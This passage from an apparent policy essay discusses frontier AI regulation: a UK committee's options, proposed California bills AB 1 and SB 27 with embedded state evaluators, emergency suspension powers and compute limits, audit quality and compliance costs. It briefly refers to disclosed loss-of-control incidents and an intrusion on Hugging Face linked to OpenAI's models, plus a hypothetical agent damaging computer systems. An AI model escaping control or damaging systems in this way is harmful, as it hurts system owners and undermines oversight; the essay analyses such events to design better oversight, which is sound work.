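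It recommends filling each gap and says five approaches may be necessary together: a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation.

A duty to prevent harm is attractive because it puts the burden on the developer without requiring Parliament to predict every danger. But a duty to prevent *all* harm would have the same fault as a literal duty to minimise it, and no developer of a widely used agent could comply. Parliament could solve this by borrowing the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" from workplace safety law. It would also have to decide whether only a regulator could enforce the duty or victims could also sue when a developer broke it.

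The committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. This would correct the main weakness of companies' safety frameworks, which is that developers decide how much danger other people should bear. It would also make the other gaps easier to fill, because an inspector can't judge whether a developer's evidence is good enough until someone has set a standard for it.

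A British statute would have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest models. Parliament could require these companies to meet its conditions before selling to British customers, but an agent run from abroad could still damage a computer in Britain. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a possible global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue in 2027.

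### Proposed powers to halt a model in California

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would go well beyond SB 53. Neither is law. The first, AB 1, would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would have to accept evaluators that the state chooses and places within the company. Newsweek reports that the bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

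According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would lower the size threshold to 10²⁵ calculations. It would also cover the kinds of loss of control that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if it put lives at imminent risk. SB 53 generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

In the Hugging Face case, some OpenAI staff saw warning signs nearly two months before the company connected its models to the intrusion. An evaluator inside the company who could question staff and report directly to the state might have raised the alarm weeks earlier, but only if they had learned of those signs and understood why they mattered. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook, so the state should rotate them.

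Officials using an emergency power have to act on incomplete evidence, so they will sometimes halt a safe model. Stopping the invented agent for a week deprives people of benefits worth about $400,000. If officials see a 10% chance that it will otherwise do $20 million of damage that week, stopping it prevents an expected loss of $2 million. Fairly weak evidence can therefore justify a short suspension, but a long one needs much better evidence. The law should require officials to lift a suspension by a fixed date unless they can show why it must continue.

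The second bill, SB 27, addresses the speed of AI development. Developers would publish monthly figures for the computing power they used to reduce risk, do research and serve customers, and an independent party would verify them. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research and require them to devote a minimum share to reducing risk. It could also delay a developer's own use of models that automate AI research.

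Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1, provided that some technical problems are fixed. He also supports SB 27, but says he wouldn't have a year earlier, for fear that the state might apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks it is worth risking that because AI capable of improving itself could be less than a year away. Several employees of leading AI companies have welcomed the bills, though one, from OpenAI, has doubts about limiting research to a fraction of a company's computing power.

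Those doubts are reasonable. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of computing power for research and 40 for everything else, and the state limits research to half of the total. The developer could cut its research to 40 units, but it could instead buy 20 more units for serving customers and leave its research unchanged. A limit on the absolute amount of computing power used for research would close this loophole. But better methods could still let the developer make faster progress with the same computing power, so officials would have to keep revising the limit.

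Requiring a minimum share of spending to go towards reducing risk has a similar weakness, because a company could comply with expensive work that makes nobody safer, or by relabelling research it would have done anyway. The requirement could still help at companies that now spend very little on this, but officials should judge a model mainly by the evidence that it is safe.

### Audits and box-ticking

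Critics of safety regulation often warn that companies will produce the right documents and change nothing. Some evidence supports this concern. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research on New York City's rules for auditing hiring software for bias. The audits established that companies had followed a procedure, but left the correction of any problem to other mechanisms. Gaikwad and colleagues also cite a review that could verify agencies' compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 federal requirements on AI.

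The Illinois law is open to the same criticism. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors under the law check whether a company complies with its own standards. Suppose the invented agent's developer were covered by the law and its framework allowed one damaged system in 10,000 sessions. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the developer had followed it even though the agent damaged 1,000 systems a year.

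Such an audit still makes it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it, something outsiders have had no reliable way of discovering. Legislators can make audits more useful by requiring the auditor to choose which records to inspect, repeat some of the tests and say whether the company's own limits are defensible. The law should also oblige a developer to fix any serious failure the auditor finds or stop deployment, because otherwise the audit will mostly just document failures.

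Auditors need to be independent of the companies that pay them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, says the bill would have a government watchdog report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to report incidents within 72 hours. Three of its four definitions of a critical incident don't require anyone to have suffered harm, which would help officials learn from near misses.

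A more practical objection is that there may be nobody to do the audits. When Illinois legislators were debating SB 315, the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) argued that no infrastructure existed anywhere to carry them out credibly. That is a good reason to phase the requirement in rather than drop it, because few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license the auditors. Licensing would give customers and the public some assurance that the auditors were competent.

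### Cost and conflicting rules

CCIA, an association of technology companies, argued that requiring independent audits in New York would create inflexible costs without making anyone safer. But the state laws' main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. A $3 million audit would take 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and much less of OpenAI's. If the audit prevented one incident like the attack on Hugging Face, it might save the developer more than $3 million in investigation and lost time.

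The cost matters more for small developers, so AB 1 would apply its strongest requirements only to the largest ones. Small developers can't be exempt from basic precautions, though, because a start-up owes these to outsiders as much as a large company does.

Differences between laws add to the cost. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, warns that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and calls for a federal statute to replace them. The draft Great American AI Act, which has not been formally introduced in Congress, would for three years override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with parts of California's new bills.

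Dunne argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois form a fairly coherent system because they share definitions and core duties, with Illinois adding audits. He also expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many did with European privacy law, because running separate systems for each market would cost more.

All three states have also prepared for federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer may follow a federal standard instead of the state's if state officials decide the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. In California and New York this applies only to incident reports, while in Illinois it also applies to safety frameworks and audits. A developer could then satisfy several governments with one report.

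These provisions save developers nothing until suitable federal standards exist. A single national law would be simpler for developers and could protect people in the 47 states without such a law. It should replace the state laws only if it protects people at least as well, because a weak national law would lower developers' costs by exposing everyone else to more danger.
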